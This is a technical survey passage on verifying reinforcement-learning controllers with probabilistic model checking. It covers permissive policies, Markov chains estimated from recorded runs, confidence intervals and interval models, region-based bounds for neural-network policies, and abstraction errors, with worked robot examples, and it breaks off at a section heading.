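A *permissive policy* can allow a set of actions in a state instead of fixing one. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015), Dräger, Forejt and colleagues wanted controllers that keep working when an action unexpectedly becomes unavailable. In their example, a robot has to reach a location in at most 5 moves on average, while a second robot may get in its way. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average and going east first takes at most 5, so the controller can allow both. They call a permissive policy *sound* if every ordinary policy that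 stays within the allowed actions meets the requirement, and they look for the sound policy that forbids as little as possible.

COOL-MC starts from the other end, with a policy that already exists. The taxi's policy takes the fuel level as one of its inputs, but a real taxi might have an imprecise gauge. The user therefore puts fuel levels into groups, for instance 8, 9 and 10 together. If K is the group that contains the current level i, and q stands for all other variables, the permissive policy allows

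τ(q, i) = ⋃ π(q, k), taken over all k in K

Restricting the model to actions that the trained policy would take at some fuel level in the group gives a smaller MDP. Storm then computes the lowest and highest probability over all the ways to choose among the allowed actions. The trained policy's own action is always allowed, so the policy's probability lies within this range.

Suppose the robot's model also includes a battery level, which doesn't affect the risk on either route. The policy takes the passage when the battery is low and the detour when it is full. With all battery levels in one group, either route is possible each time the robot visits the start, and the crash probability lies between 0.0196 and 0.0526. A requirement of 0.06 would hold no matter how wrong the battery gauge was. The actual requirement of 0.03 falls inside the range, so the check is inconclusive, and the engineer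 has to use smaller groups or check the policy exactly. In the taxi experiments in *COOL-MC*, the range narrowed as the groups covered fewer fuel levels.

*Feature remapping* is a related option that gives a single probability. It replaces the policy's input with a coarser value, so that the policy always receives 6 when the taxi has 6 to 10 units of fuel. The policy still chooses one action in each state, so the result is an ordinary Markov chain. However, the probability applies to the policy with the coarser input, and the original policy's risk may be higher or lower.

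### What the computed probability guarantees

The computed probability is exact, up to numerical error, only for the written model, and neither COOL-MC nor Storm can detect errors in that model.

The tool doesn't require the policy to have been trained on the model used for the check. In one experiment in *COOL-MC*, the policy learned to cross a slippery frozen lake in OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of training environments, and the check used a separate PRISM model of the same lake. The computed probability of falling into the water was 0.18. Gross later calculated that no policy can reach the goal in this environment with a probability above 0.822, so the trained policy was close to the best possible. But the tool assumes no formal relation between the two versions of the lake, so if the ice were less slippery in the PRISM model than in the training environment, the check would still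 run and return a probability of falling that was too low.

The bridge study, *COOL-MC*, found a 3.5% probability that its policy violates the safety requirement within 20 years. The study uses invented transition probabilities and warns against relying on the absolute figures. Such a result can show that the policy is riskier than the best one in the model, whose risk is 0, but it is weak evidence about any real bridge.

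A model can also leave out rare events, which matter most when the probability being computed is small. The platelet model in *COOL-MC* excludes daily demand above 20 units, although under the distribution it is based on, demand would exceed 20 on about one Wednesday in 10,000. This omission hardly matters for the trained policy, which runs out of stock within 200 steps with probability 0.029. For the best possible policy, the model puts that probability at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the excluded days could easily add more risk than that.

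The guarantee also covers only the modelled task. Gross checked six taxi policies whose weights a language model had written. All six completed two jobs with probability 1, but when he changed the number of jobs in the model to three, two of the six completed the third job with probability 0.

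## Estimating the Markov chain from recorded or simulated runs

Writing a PRISM model requires knowing the transition probabilities, which are usually unknown for a system like a robot arm that reaches past an obstacle. Engineers can instead run the system many times, on real hardware or in a simulator, and estimate the probabilities from the observed frequencies.

### Counting transitions

Let N(s, a) be the number of times the agent took action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) the number of those times when s′ came next. The estimated transition probability is

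T̂(s, a, s′) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

Combining these estimates with the policy gives a Markov chain. A simpler method is to ignore the actions and count how often s′ follows s, but those counts depend on both the environment and the policy, so they can't be used once the policy changes.

Suppose engineers don't know the probabilities for the robot with two routes, so they record 48 runs. In two of them the robot returns from the passage to the start and chooses again, so the runs contain 50 choices, 40 for the passage and 10 for the detour.

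| State | Visits | Goal next | Crash next | Back to s0 | Stays in s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (passage) | 40 | 36 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| s2 (detour) | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The estimated chain has a crash probability of 0.0417 from s0, compared with the true value of 0.0458. The estimate is exactly 2/48, the share of runs that crashed. If the log consists of complete runs of one policy from one starting state, and every probability in the chain is an observed frequency, the computed probability of ever crashing always equals the share of runs that crashed. Counting crashes is therefore enough to get this number, but the chain also shows where the risk arises, and engineers can substitute a different policy without recording new runs.

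### Air hockey, reaching and working beside people

Shashank Pathak, Luca Pulina, Giorgio Metta and Armando Tacchella, most of them based in Genoa, developed this approach for robots between 2010 and 2015. *Safe and effective learning* (Metta, Natale and colleagues, 2010) is an early paper in the series.

A robot's joint angles are continuous, so the exact same state almost never recurs and transition probabilities can't be estimated by counting. The group therefore divided each variable into a finite number of values. *Verification-Enhanced Learning for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella, 2015) presents this as a compromise between verification and learning. Verification can handle large discrete state spaces but becomes undecidable when there are infinitely many states. Learning on discrete states suffers because the number of states multiplies with every added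 variable. With ten values each, three variables give 1,000 states and six give a million, and each state needs enough visits for a usable estimate. Merging states also causes errors that more data can't remove.

*Verification of Agents learning through Reinforcement*, by Pathak, Metta and colleagues, shows the whole procedure on a simulated robotic arm trained to defend a goal in air hockey. The state consisted of p and α, which appear to describe the puck's path, and θ, presumably the arm's angle. The action was a change in θ. Every 20 milliseconds the learning program received the state, sent an action to the simulator, and got back the next state and a set of event flags. It stored each step and replayed some at random to speed up learning. The stored steps also contain all the data needed to count transitions.

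Learning produced a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return after taking action a in state s. The group turned the table into a stochastic policy with the softmax formula:

π(a|s) = e^(κQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(κQ(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b, and κ sets how strongly the policy favours actions with high values. At κ = 0 every action is equally likely, and a very large κ makes the policy almost deterministic. If the robot with two routes had learned values of 0.844 for the passage and 0.805 for the detour, it would take the passage about 80% of the time at κ = 36, with a crash probability of 0.046, and 60% of the time at κ = 10, with a crash probability of 0.039. The crash probability depends on κ as well as the learned values, so a check is valid only if it uses the same κ as the deployed robot.

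Pathak and colleagues then estimated the next-state probabilities from simulation and used PRISM and MRMC to compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state. They considered unsafe states both as failures, which halt the run, and as faults. They trained the policy for up to 10,000 episodes and found that they could repair it afterwards without making it play worse. The simulator used simple two-dimensional physics, so the computed risk applies to the simulated table. The group's earlier air hockey work had used a real table, but with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

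In *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013), Metta, Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella moved to the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. It had to reach for objects close to obstacles, with a limit on the probability of a collision. It learned in a simulator because trial and error could have damaged the real robot. They report that automated correction was feasible and "highly effective" in bounding the probability of unsafe behaviour. In *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?* (2014), Pathak, Metta and Tacchella made the general case for this extra step, arguing that learning with several objectives at once isn't enough to make a robot's behaviour safe overall. They also restricted their method to certain kinds of state space.

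In *A Case for Robust AI in Robotics*, Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella describe the most ambitious case, a robot that watches a person work at a shared workspace and then helps with the task or finishes it. In the factory, the robot first observes a trainer. Experts use those observations for a simulator in which the robot learns, and a model checker tests the resulting policy. If the policy fails, the experts can change the reward, the configuration or the way they collect data. After delivery, the robot observes its new owner and learns again, and the new policy has to pass a check on a model built from the new observations. If it fails, software tries to repair it and checks it again before the robot may use it.

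According to *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction* (2015), existing methods could not yet solve this problem in a fully satisfactory way. The paper uses a factory-to-home scenario of this kind and describes the team's earlier test cases as relatively simple and confined. It tests whether a model checker can verify a negligible collision probability and whether repair still works after a user has adjusted the robot.

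The home stage seems less trustworthy than the factory stage, because its data come from one household and perhaps a single afternoon. The simulator can generate a million runs from these data, which makes the estimated chain match the simulator very closely. But if the owner never reached across the robot's path that afternoon, the extra runs won't include that movement either.

In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang later built a Markov chain for robots with neural network policies. They wrote a set of dependability requirements in temporal logic instead of a single limit on collisions.

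### A humanoid that learns to stand up

A small humanoid robot moves many joints at once to stand up, so dividing every joint angle into ten values would produce far too many states. *Bioloid Standup*, Vuotto's code for a 2016 study with Leofante, Ábrahám, Tacchella and Jansen, avoids this by starting with a scripted sequence of movements that already gets the simulated robot to its feet. The state space covers only the region around the states in that sequence, and the robot explores alternatives from there.

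An attempt ends when the robot stands, falls, collides with itself or strays too far from the known states. The checker computes the probability that an attempt ends in any way other than standing. Straying too far therefore counts as unsafe, even though the robot might have stood up from there. This is sensible because the engineers have no data about what happens that far from the known states.

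The 2016 study also monitored the robot as it ran. In 2018 two students, Parag Khanna and Suman Ghosh, updated the code for the latest version of Storm at the time. In their version, the monitoring program recomputes the unsafe probabilities after each round of attempts and repairs the policy. The students also simulated broken motors and sensors, and actions that suddenly led to collisions.

Such a loop can be slow to detect a fault if it keeps all its old counts. Suppose an action has led to 10 falls in 1,000 attempts, and then a motor breaks and the true fall rate jumps to 20%. After another 50 attempts with 10 falls, the combined estimate is 20/1,050, or 1.9%. Giving recent attempts more weight would help, but would reduce the effective sample size.

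Learning methods no longer need the script. In *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained humanoids from scratch to stand up and transferred the result to real robots. In the 2016 study, however, the script also kept the Markov chain small enough to estimate.

### How far off the counts can be

Two crashes in 40 visits to the passage give an estimated crash rate of 0.05, which happens to be the true value. But we can't rule out a rate of 0.01 or 0.15 from these visits. A rate of 0.01 would produce two or more crashes in 40 visits about 6% of the time, and a rate of 0.15 would produce two or fewer about 5% of the time.

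The Clopper-Pearson interval uses this reasoning to set limits on the crash rate. For 2 crashes in 40 visits, the lower limit is the rate at which two or more crashes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer would. The interval runs from 0.006 to 0.169. The 95% confidence level is guaranteed if the engineers fix the number of visits in advance, but not if they keep recording until the result looks good.

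The next table shows the effect on the whole run. The detour and the 0.05 chance of returning to s0 stay at their true values, and the probability of reaching the goal changes to offset any change in the crash rate.

| Visits to s1 | Crashes | 95% interval for a crash in s1 | Crash probability from s0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 0.0061 to 0.169 | 0.9% to 14.5% |
| 400 | 20 | 0.0308 to 0.0762 | 2.98% to 6.8% |
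| 4,000 | 200 | 0.0435 to 0.0572 | 4.0% to 5.2% |

With 40 visits, the policy's crash probability could be anywhere from a third of the 3% limit to almost five times that limit. Even 400 visits don't quite settle whether the policy meets the requirement, because 3% is still just inside the range. Collecting 4,000 visits may take minutes in a simulator, but on a real robot it would mean 200 crashes.

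### Interval models

An *interval model* gives each transition a lower and an upper limit instead of a single probability. The probabilities leaving a state must still add up to 1. The highest crash probability that the limits allow satisfies

x(s) = max Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

where the maximum covers every choice of P(s, s′) within the limits. Replacing max with min gives the lowest. To find the maximum for one state, the software first gives every transition its lower limit. It then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous next state and filling each one up to its upper limit.

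For the passage, the counts give a probability of 0.763 to 0.972 for reaching the goal, and 0.006 to 0.169 each for crashing and returning to s0. The lower limits add up to 0.776, which leaves 0.224 to distribute. Crashing receives its share first and rises to its upper limit of 0.169. The rest raises the probability of returning to s0 to 0.067, and the goal stays at 0.763. The software does this for every state, updates the values of x, and repeats both steps until the values converge.

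An interval chain is in effect an MDP in which the environment picks the worst probabilities. Linear programming can solve MDPs exactly, but according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, it often performs worse than other approaches on systems with more than a few thousand states.

With ranges for both the passage and the detour, the robot's crash probability lies between 0.5% and 22%. Applying Clopper-Pearson directly to 2 crashes in 48 runs gives 0.5% to 14%. The interval model gives a wider range from the same data because it allows every probability to be at the bad end of its range at once. Engineers who only want the risk of the policy that produced the log should count crashes. The interval model is for risks that can't be estimated directly from the runs, such as the risk of a changed policy.

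The confidence level also needs correcting, because the model has six estimated ranges. If each has a 5% chance of missing the true value, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 30%. For 95% confidence in all six together, each range needs a level of about 99.2%, which widens the final result to between 0.2% and 30%. This correction grows slowly with the number of ranges, so it is less of a difficulty than getting enough visits to every state. In a model with 6,000 ranges, the upper limit for an event that never occurred is only about 3.4 times as high as for a single 95% range, provided the number of visits is large.

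### States with few visits or none

The robot took the detour ten times and never crashed there, so the estimated chain has no transition from the detour to a crash. For a robot that always takes the detour, the model checker therefore finds no path to an unsafe state and computes a crash probability of exactly 0, although the true probability is 0.0196.

This matters most when someone uses the chain to choose a new policy. Any method that lowers the computed risk will favour actions with no recorded crashes, and some actions have none only because the robot hardly ever tried them. The problem is visible in the interval model, where the risk of always taking the detour ranges from 0 to 38%. If crashes occurred at the true rate, the engineers would need about 1,050 detour trips to bring the upper limit below 3%.

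A common remedy is to add 1 to every count, which is equivalent to assuming beforehand that all distributions over the possible next states are equally likely. The detour's counts become 11 for the goal, 11 for staying and 1 for a crash, so the estimated risk is 1/12, or 0.083, which is more than four times the true value. The estimate is no longer zero, but with so few visits it mostly reflects the assumption.

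For a state with no visits, the only range the data support is 0 to 1. If the policy reaches that state with probability at most 0.001, the state adds at most 0.001 to the total risk. This hardly matters for a threshold of 0.03, but it could determine the result for a threshold of one in a million.

States that nobody has listed are harder to handle. After 40 visits to a known state, the chance that the next visit leads to an unlisted one could still be as high as 8.8%. A cautious model assigns that probability to an extra state and treats it as unsafe, much as the standing-up study does with robots that stray too far. With 40 visits per state, this alone could push the upper limit far above 3%.

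### Getting stronger guarantees from the same data

*Decision under Uncertainty* (Jansen, 2024) lists guarantees for data-driven problems among the major remaining challenges. One of its sample requirements allows a crash probability of at most 0.001%. To support that figure with 95% confidence by counting crashes alone, engineers would need about 300,000 runs without a crash.

Methods for *safe policy improvement* take a fixed dataset and the policy that produced it, and look for a new policy that is "safe" in the sense that it performs better than the old one with high confidence. If the old policy crashes too often, the new one may too, so it still needs a check against the limit.

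*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses knowledge about how transition probabilities depend on shared parameters. For example, suppose a building has ten passages of the same design, and the robot's wheels slip equally often in each. With 40 visits and 2 crashes per passage, ten separate estimates would each have a range of 0.006 to 0.169. Pooling the data gives 400 visits and 20 crashes, and one range of 0.031 to 0.076 for all ten. If the assumption is wrong, for example because one passage has a wet floor, pooling hides that passage's higher crash rate.

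## Bounding the risk when states are continuous

The angle of a pole and the speed of a car are real numbers, so a Markov chain with one state per situation would have infinitely many states. The Genoa group made its chains finite by merging similar states, which causes an error of unknown size. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also merge states, but their software tracks everything that could happen from any of the merged states. This gives a sound bound, a limit that the true probability can't exceed as long as the model of the environment is correct.

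Continuous variables are easy to handle if the robot always starts from the same state. With two possible outcomes per step, it can be in at most 2⁷ = 128 states after seven steps, and a model checker can treat those as an ordinary Markov chain. But a real robot starts somewhere within a range, which contains infinitely many states. Checking a fine grid of them misses the states in between and is slow. In *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Bacci (2021) tried listing every state to three decimal places, and anything beyond six steps took more than five hours.

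### From regions to an interval MDP

Bacci and Parker's 2020 method is for a deterministic policy whose commands sometimes go wrong. In their experiments, each action accidentally runs twice with probability 0.2. The software works with boxes, which give a range for every variable, and does the following for each box:

1. Cut the box into pieces on which the network always picks the same action.
2. For each piece and each possible outcome of the action, compute a new box that contains every state the robot could be in next.
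3. Count the new box as a failure if it contains even one unsafe state. Otherwise repeat the procedure for it, up to the chosen number of steps.

For the first step, the software adds a layer to the network. The layer's output is negative exactly when the network picks a given action. The software then computes upper and lower bounds on this output over the box. If the upper bound is negative, the network picks the action everywhere in the box, and if the lower bound is positive, it picks the action nowhere in the box. Otherwise, the software halves the box along its longest side and repeats the check on each half.

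The result is an MDP instead of a Markov chain because a box usually has several pieces and the robot could be in any of them. The model represents the piece as a nondeterministic choice, and the model checker uses the worst piece at every step.

A stochastic policy is harder to analyze because its action probabilities can differ between any two states in a region. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) therefore build an *interval MDP*, which has open choices and gives each transition a range of probabilities. These ranges come from differences between the states in a region, so more data would not narrow them as it would in an interval model estimated from recorded runs.

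Let x_k(R) be the bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from region R. If R contains an unsafe state, x_k(R) = 1. Otherwise x₀(R) = 0 and, for k of at least 1,

x_k(R) = max Σ P(R, j, R′) · x_{k−1}(R′)

where the maximum covers every piece j of R and every choice of probabilities within the ranges. To see why this is sound, take any real state in R. It lies in one of the pieces, its action probabilities lie within that piece's ranges, and each of its next states lies inside the corresponding next region. The maximum therefore includes what really happens from that state, and the same argument applies at every later step.

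### A robot in front of a wall

In an invented example, a robot starts between 1 and 3 metres from a wall. At each step it either drives forward 1.5 metres or waits, and it crashes if the distance falls below 0. Under the policy, the probability of driving forward rises with the distance: 0.01 at 0.5 metres, 0.05 at 1 metre, 0.2 at 1.5 metres, 0.5 at 2 metres and 0.95 at 3 metres. The engineers want to bound the probability of a crash within two steps.

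If the software treats the whole starting range as one region, the probability of driving forward is anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95, and driving forward leads to distances from −0.5 to 1.5 metres. Some of those distances are crashes, so the software counts the whole next region as a crash. In the worst case, the robot crashes on the first step with probability 0.95, or waits and crashes on the second, which gives a total of 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. This bound is useless because it combines the high probability of driving forward at 3 metres with the danger of doing so at 1 metre, and a robot can't be at both distances at once.

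| Starting regions (metres) | Bound for each region | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.9975 | 0.9975 |
| 1 to 2; 2 to 3 | 0.75; 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1 to 1.5; 1.5 to 2; 2 to 3 | 0.36; 0.005; 0.19 | 0.36 |

With three regions the bound can't be improved, because a robot that starts just under 1.5 metres from the wall crashes with a probability of almost 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. In most real cases, however, the bound stays above the true value.

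### Bounding the network's action probabilities

In the example, the policy's probabilities over a region are easy to read off. For a neural network, Bacci and Parker compute them by optimisation. The network gives each action a score, which softmax turns into a probability. The software finds the lowest score lᵢ and the highest score uᵢ that each action i can have anywhere in the region. The probability of action j is then at most

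e^(uⱼ) / (e^(uⱼ) + Σ e^(lᵢ))

where the sum runs over all the other actions. (The published formula has 1 − lᵢ in place of lᵢ, which looks like a slip.) Swapping the highest and lowest scores gives the lower limit. For example, if the score for accelerating lies between 1 and 2 and the score for braking between 0 and 0.5, the car accelerates with a probability between 0.62 and 0.88. The true range may be narrower, since the extreme scores of the two actions may belong to different states.

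Finding uⱼ means maximising one output of the network over all inputs in the region. Everything in the network up to the scores is linear except for the hidden neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum y and outputs h = max(0, y). The software gives every hidden neuron an extra variable b, which must be 0 or 1, and adds the constraints

0 ≤ h − y ≤ M·b and 0 ≤ h ≤ M·(1 − b)

where M is a number larger than any value that can occur. If b = 0, the first constraint forces h = y, which the second allows only if y isn't negative. If b = 1, the second forces h = 0, and the first then allows only a y of at most 0. Together they describe the neuron exactly.

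This is a *mixed-integer linear program*, and standard solvers can find its exact maximum, but the solving time can grow very quickly with the number of 0-or-1 variables. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 128 such variables, and each region requires solving two of these problems per action.

### The shape of the regions and where to split them

Boxes often fit the set of possible states poorly. In a cruise-control task, a faster car closes more of the gap to the car in front, so after one step the possible combinations of speed and gap form a slanted shape. A box around that shape also includes combinations that can't occur, and these lead to more impossible combinations at the next step.

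Bacci and Parker's 2022 method therefore uses *template polyhedra*. A template is a fixed list of directions δ, and a region consists of all states s that satisfy δ·s ≤ c for every direction, with a separate limit c for each. If the state is a speed v and a gap d, the directions v, −v, d and −d give rectangles. Adding the directions v + d, v − d, −v + d and −v − d gives octagons, and users can choose other slopes to suit the task. To find the next region, the software maximises δ·s′ for each direction over all possible next states s′.

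A region's *spread* is the largest gap between the upper and lower limits on any action's probability. The software keeps splitting regions until each one's spread is at most φ, a number the user sets. To save time, it first runs the network on 1,000 random states in a region. If any action's probability varies by more than φ across these states, it splits the region without solving the optimisation problems. It tries every direction in the template and picks the cut that best separates states where an action is likely from states where it is unlikely.

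This rule doesn't depend on where the danger is. In the wall example with φ = 0.5, the starting range has a spread of 0.9, so the software would have to split it. If it cut at 2 metres, both halves would have a spread of 0.45, and it would stop with a bound of 0.75. The useful cut is at 1.5 metres, where driving forward starts to hit the wall. The 2020 method does account for danger, by splitting the starting regions whose bounds are too high and recomputing their bounds. Bacci suggests adding a similar rule to the later method.

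### Horizons, region counts and bounds

Bacci and Parker trained networks for the 2020 method on two tasks, CartPole (four variables) and balancing a pendulum (two variables). Both analyses covered seven steps. The pendulum model grew from about 160,000 states to 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, and its analysis took roughly 50 minutes. The CartPole model had up to 75,000 states, and its analysis took about 30 minutes. The bound was exactly 0 for part of the pendulum's starting range. It was close to 0 in most of CartPole's range, but according to Bacci it reached 0.33 in a few regions.

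The next table shows selected 2022 results for stochastic policies. The ball's state is its height and speed, and the policy has to keep it bouncing. The state for cruise control is the position and speed of two cars, and the pendulum's state again has two variables. "Merging" means that the software saves work by treating a new region as an old one if the old one entirely contains it.

| Task | Steps | Shape | φ | Merging | States in model | Bound | Minutes |
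|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small starting range | 20 | Rectangle | 0.1 | yes | 411 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball, large starting range | 20 | Rectangle | 0.1 | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, large starting range | 20 | Rectangle | 0.1 | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, large starting range | 20 | Octagon | 0.1 | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangle | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
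| Cruise control | 7 | Octagon | 0.5 | no | 5,895 | 0.12 | 52 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagon | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Custom | 0.33 | yes | 9,234 | 0.47 | 70 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Custom | 0.33 | no | 14,626 | 0.038 | 113 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangle | 0.5 | no | 16,695 | 0.057 | 69 |

A high bound can be misleading. For the ball, rectangles with merging gave a bound of 0.63, while octagons proved that the same policy never fails within 20 steps. The method has no lower bound that could show that a policy is unsafe, so if the upper bound is above the required limit, engineers have to split further or look for real failures in simulation.

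The custom template gave a disappointing bound of 0.47. Bacci chose its slopes to follow the line where the cruise-control policy switches between braking and accelerating. In one part of the state space, this reduced the number of regions to 25, compared with 334 octagons or 450 rectangles. But larger regions are more likely to touch an unsafe state, and with merging they also absorb many smaller regions around them, which probably explains the result.

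The horizons are very short, mostly the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours, and the pendulum check timed out at seven steps. In the thesis, a cruise control step lasts 0.1 seconds, so seven steps cover 0.7 seconds. The car starts at least 3 metres behind the car in front and drives at most 4 metres per second faster, so even at full acceleration it can close a gap of only about 3 metres in that time. Almost every starting state therefore has a true crash probability of 0, and we can infer little about the risk over a whole journey from the bound of 0.031.

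Bacci's thesis describes a way to verify that deterministic policies are safe over an unlimited number of steps. The software searches for a set of regions that contains no unsafe state and that the system can never leave. It found one for all 11 ball policies, 20 of 22 cruise-control policies and, depending on the length of a step, 3 or 4 of 6 cart policies. The cruise-control and cart tasks needed custom templates. A stochastic policy rarely has such a set, because it picks every action with at least some small probability, and a long enough run of bad actions usually leads out of any safe set.

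### Training the policy on regions

Much of this work goes into finding out what a network does across a region. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training the policy on regions from the start. It divides the state space into a grid and gives the network the limits of the current cell instead of the exact state. For a car at position 0.19 with speed 0.01, for example, the network receives "position 0 to 0.2, speed 0 to 0.02". The network therefore picks the same action everywhere in a cell, so the software has to run it only once per cell.

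The size of the cells affects both training and checking. Coarser cells lowered the reward for CartPole and for a car that has to climb a hill, but made no difference on a pendulum task. With fine cells, the pendulum check covered about 1,100 cells in 2 seconds, and the hill-climbing check covered 1.3 million in about 20 minutes. CartPole and a line of four cars both reached the limit of 10 million cells, after about four and six hours respectively. The software had found no violation by then, but this doesn't prove that none exists, because some cells remained unchecked.

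*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) automates the choice of cell size. Training starts with large cells. If the check fails, the software splits the cells where it failed, but only along the variables that the requirement mentions, and then resumes training. On six control tasks, the final policies passed all 16 checks, and their rewards were close to those of ordinary training. The verification tool Verisig 2.0 completed only 8 of the 16 checks on ordinarily trained networks, but it did not support the requirement in 6 of the remaining 8.

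Network size also hardly affects the checking time with *Trainify*. When the hill-climbing network grew from 16 to 200 neurons per layer, the time to check one requirement rose from 27 to 29 seconds with *Trainify*, but from 46 to 3,709 seconds with Verisig on the ordinary networks.

The main drawback of this method is that it can't check an existing policy. The deployed controller also has to use the same grid as the checker, and it can't react to differences within a cell. Vinzent et al., in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, refine the regions automatically for an already trained network. Their software also has to detect false alarms, which are paths to an unsafe state that exist only because the abstraction allows actions the network would never choose.

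Both of Jin's methods also give only yes-or-no answers for deterministic policies. *Trainify* proposes adding the network's action probabilities to the transitions and checking the result with PRISM. This would remove the ranges, since a stochastic policy would have the same probabilities throughout a cell. But it wouldn't produce an ordinary Markov chain, because the same action can lead to different cells depending on where in the current cell the robot is. The model would have to allow all of these outcomes, so its bound could still be too high.

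### What the bounds assume about the dynamics

All of these methods need equations that give the next state for every state and action, because the software has to calculate where a whole region of states can lead. A simulator whose equations aren't available isn't enough, since each run shows only where one state leads. Bacci and Parker assume that the equations are exact and that the only randomness comes from the faults or the policy.

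If the real robot has more friction than the equations assume, its next state may lie outside the region the software computed, and the bound no longer applies. Engineers can enlarge every next region by a margin for such errors. Jin and colleagues did this for the pendulum, and a margin of 0.1 on its angular speed increased the number of cells from 1,100 to 10,000. Errors in the robot's sensors need a margin too. In Bacci's cruise-control task, allowing for sensor errors of up to 0.05 reduced the number of policies the software could prove safe from 20 of 22 to 5. Engineers have to choose the margin from measurements, and the true maximum error may be larger than any they have measured.

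## Testing whether the abstraction matches the real system

A chain can meet the requirement while the real robot is unsafe. There are four main ways for this to happen:

- The chain treats two situations as one state, although one of them is much more dangerous.
- The risk depends on something the state leaves out, such as brake wear, so the Markov property doesn't hold.
- The simulator or the written model differs from the real machine.
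- The environment changes after the check.

More runs of the same kind reduce sampling error but don't fix any of these problems. The region bounds in the previous section avoid the first problem because they use the worst part of every region, but they need exact equations.

### Two situations in one state

Suppose the passage state s1 of the robot with two routes hides two situations. If the robot enters the passage slowly, it crashes with probability 0.01, and if it enters fast, it crashes with probability 0.41. The trained policy enters slowly nine times out of ten, so the average is

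0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05

which is the value in the chain. For this policy, the computed crash probability of 0.0458 is correct.

Since 0.0458 is above the limit of 0.03, engineers repair the policy so that it takes the passage with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8. The chain now gives 0.0292, so the policy passes. But the repair also changed the network's behaviour in other ways, and the robot now enters the passage slowly half the time and fast half the time. The average crash probability there is therefore 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.21.

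| Policy | Probability of taking the passage | Slow to fast entries | Crash probability in the chain | Real crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 9 to 1 | 0.0458 | 0.0458 |
| Repaired | 0.3 | 1 to 1 | 0.0292 | 0.0779 |

The repaired policy passes the check although it is riskier than the original. The 0.05 in the chain depended on how the old policy drove, so the chain that justified the repair does not describe the repaired policy. Collecting more data from the old policy would only make the engineers more confident in a number that is wrong for the new one.

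### A risk that depends on the past

Even if the policy stays the same, a hidden variable can make some of the chain's results wrong. Suppose the robot returns from the passage to s0 only when a box blocks its way, and the box is still there on the next attempt. The robot crashes with probability 0.033 on its first attempt and 0.45 on an attempt after a return. In this chain, 4% of attempts follow a return, so the average crash probability per attempt is still 0.05, and the crash probability for a whole run is still 0.0458.

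However, a robot that has just returned to s0 now has a 38% chance of crashing if it carries on. The chain gives 4.6%, because it uses the same state s0 for a fresh start and a return. Anyone who used the chain to decide whether a returning robot may try again would get the wrong answer. As with a policy that has memory, the solution is to split s0 into two states.

### How small errors add up over a run

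If engineers know roughly how far the model's transition probabilities are from the real ones, they can bound the error in the computed probability. The usual measure is the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of next states. For example, if the model's probabilities for the passage are 0.05 for a crash and 0.90 for reaching the goal, but the real ones are 0.06 and 0.89, the distance is 0.01.

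Suppose the distance is at most ε in every state. Imagine running the model and the real system side by side from the same state. We can pair up their random outcomes so that both move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. After H steps, they have stayed together the whole time with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. As long as they stay together, the same things happen in both, so the probability of any event within H steps differs by at most

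1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, prove the simpler bound Hε by induction on the number of steps.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 30, Hε is 0.03, which equals the robot's risk limit. The exact expression gives 0.0296, so the requirement is guaranteed only if the computed crash probability is at most 0.0004. To keep model error to a tenth of the limit, engineers would need ε = 0.0001. This is hard to achieve by counting transitions, because ten times the precision takes about 100 times as many visits.

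The bound can't be improved in general. Bian and Abate (2017) prove this in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* with two states, one that stays safe forever and one that leads to a bad outcome with probability ε at every step. After k steps, their probabilities of having reached the bad outcome differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With no limit on the number of steps, the difference is 1 for any ε > 0.

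If runs end quickly, engineers can get a much tighter bound that needs no horizon by replacing H with the average number of steps in a run. The robot's runs last 2.28 steps on average, so an error of 0.001 in every state changes its crash probability by at most 0.0023. Engineers can also multiply each state's error by the average number of visits to that state. The robot visits the passage 0.83 times per run, so an error of 0.01 there contributes at most 0.0083. This equals the increase from 0.0458 to 0.0541 calculated earlier for this error, whereas the general bound would allow 0.26 over 30 steps.

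The same calculation applies when the environment changes after the check. If the detour's crash probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 per step, the total risk for a robot that always takes the detour rises from 0.0196 to 0.0392, so this small change in one transition is enough to make it fail the check.

### When merging is safe

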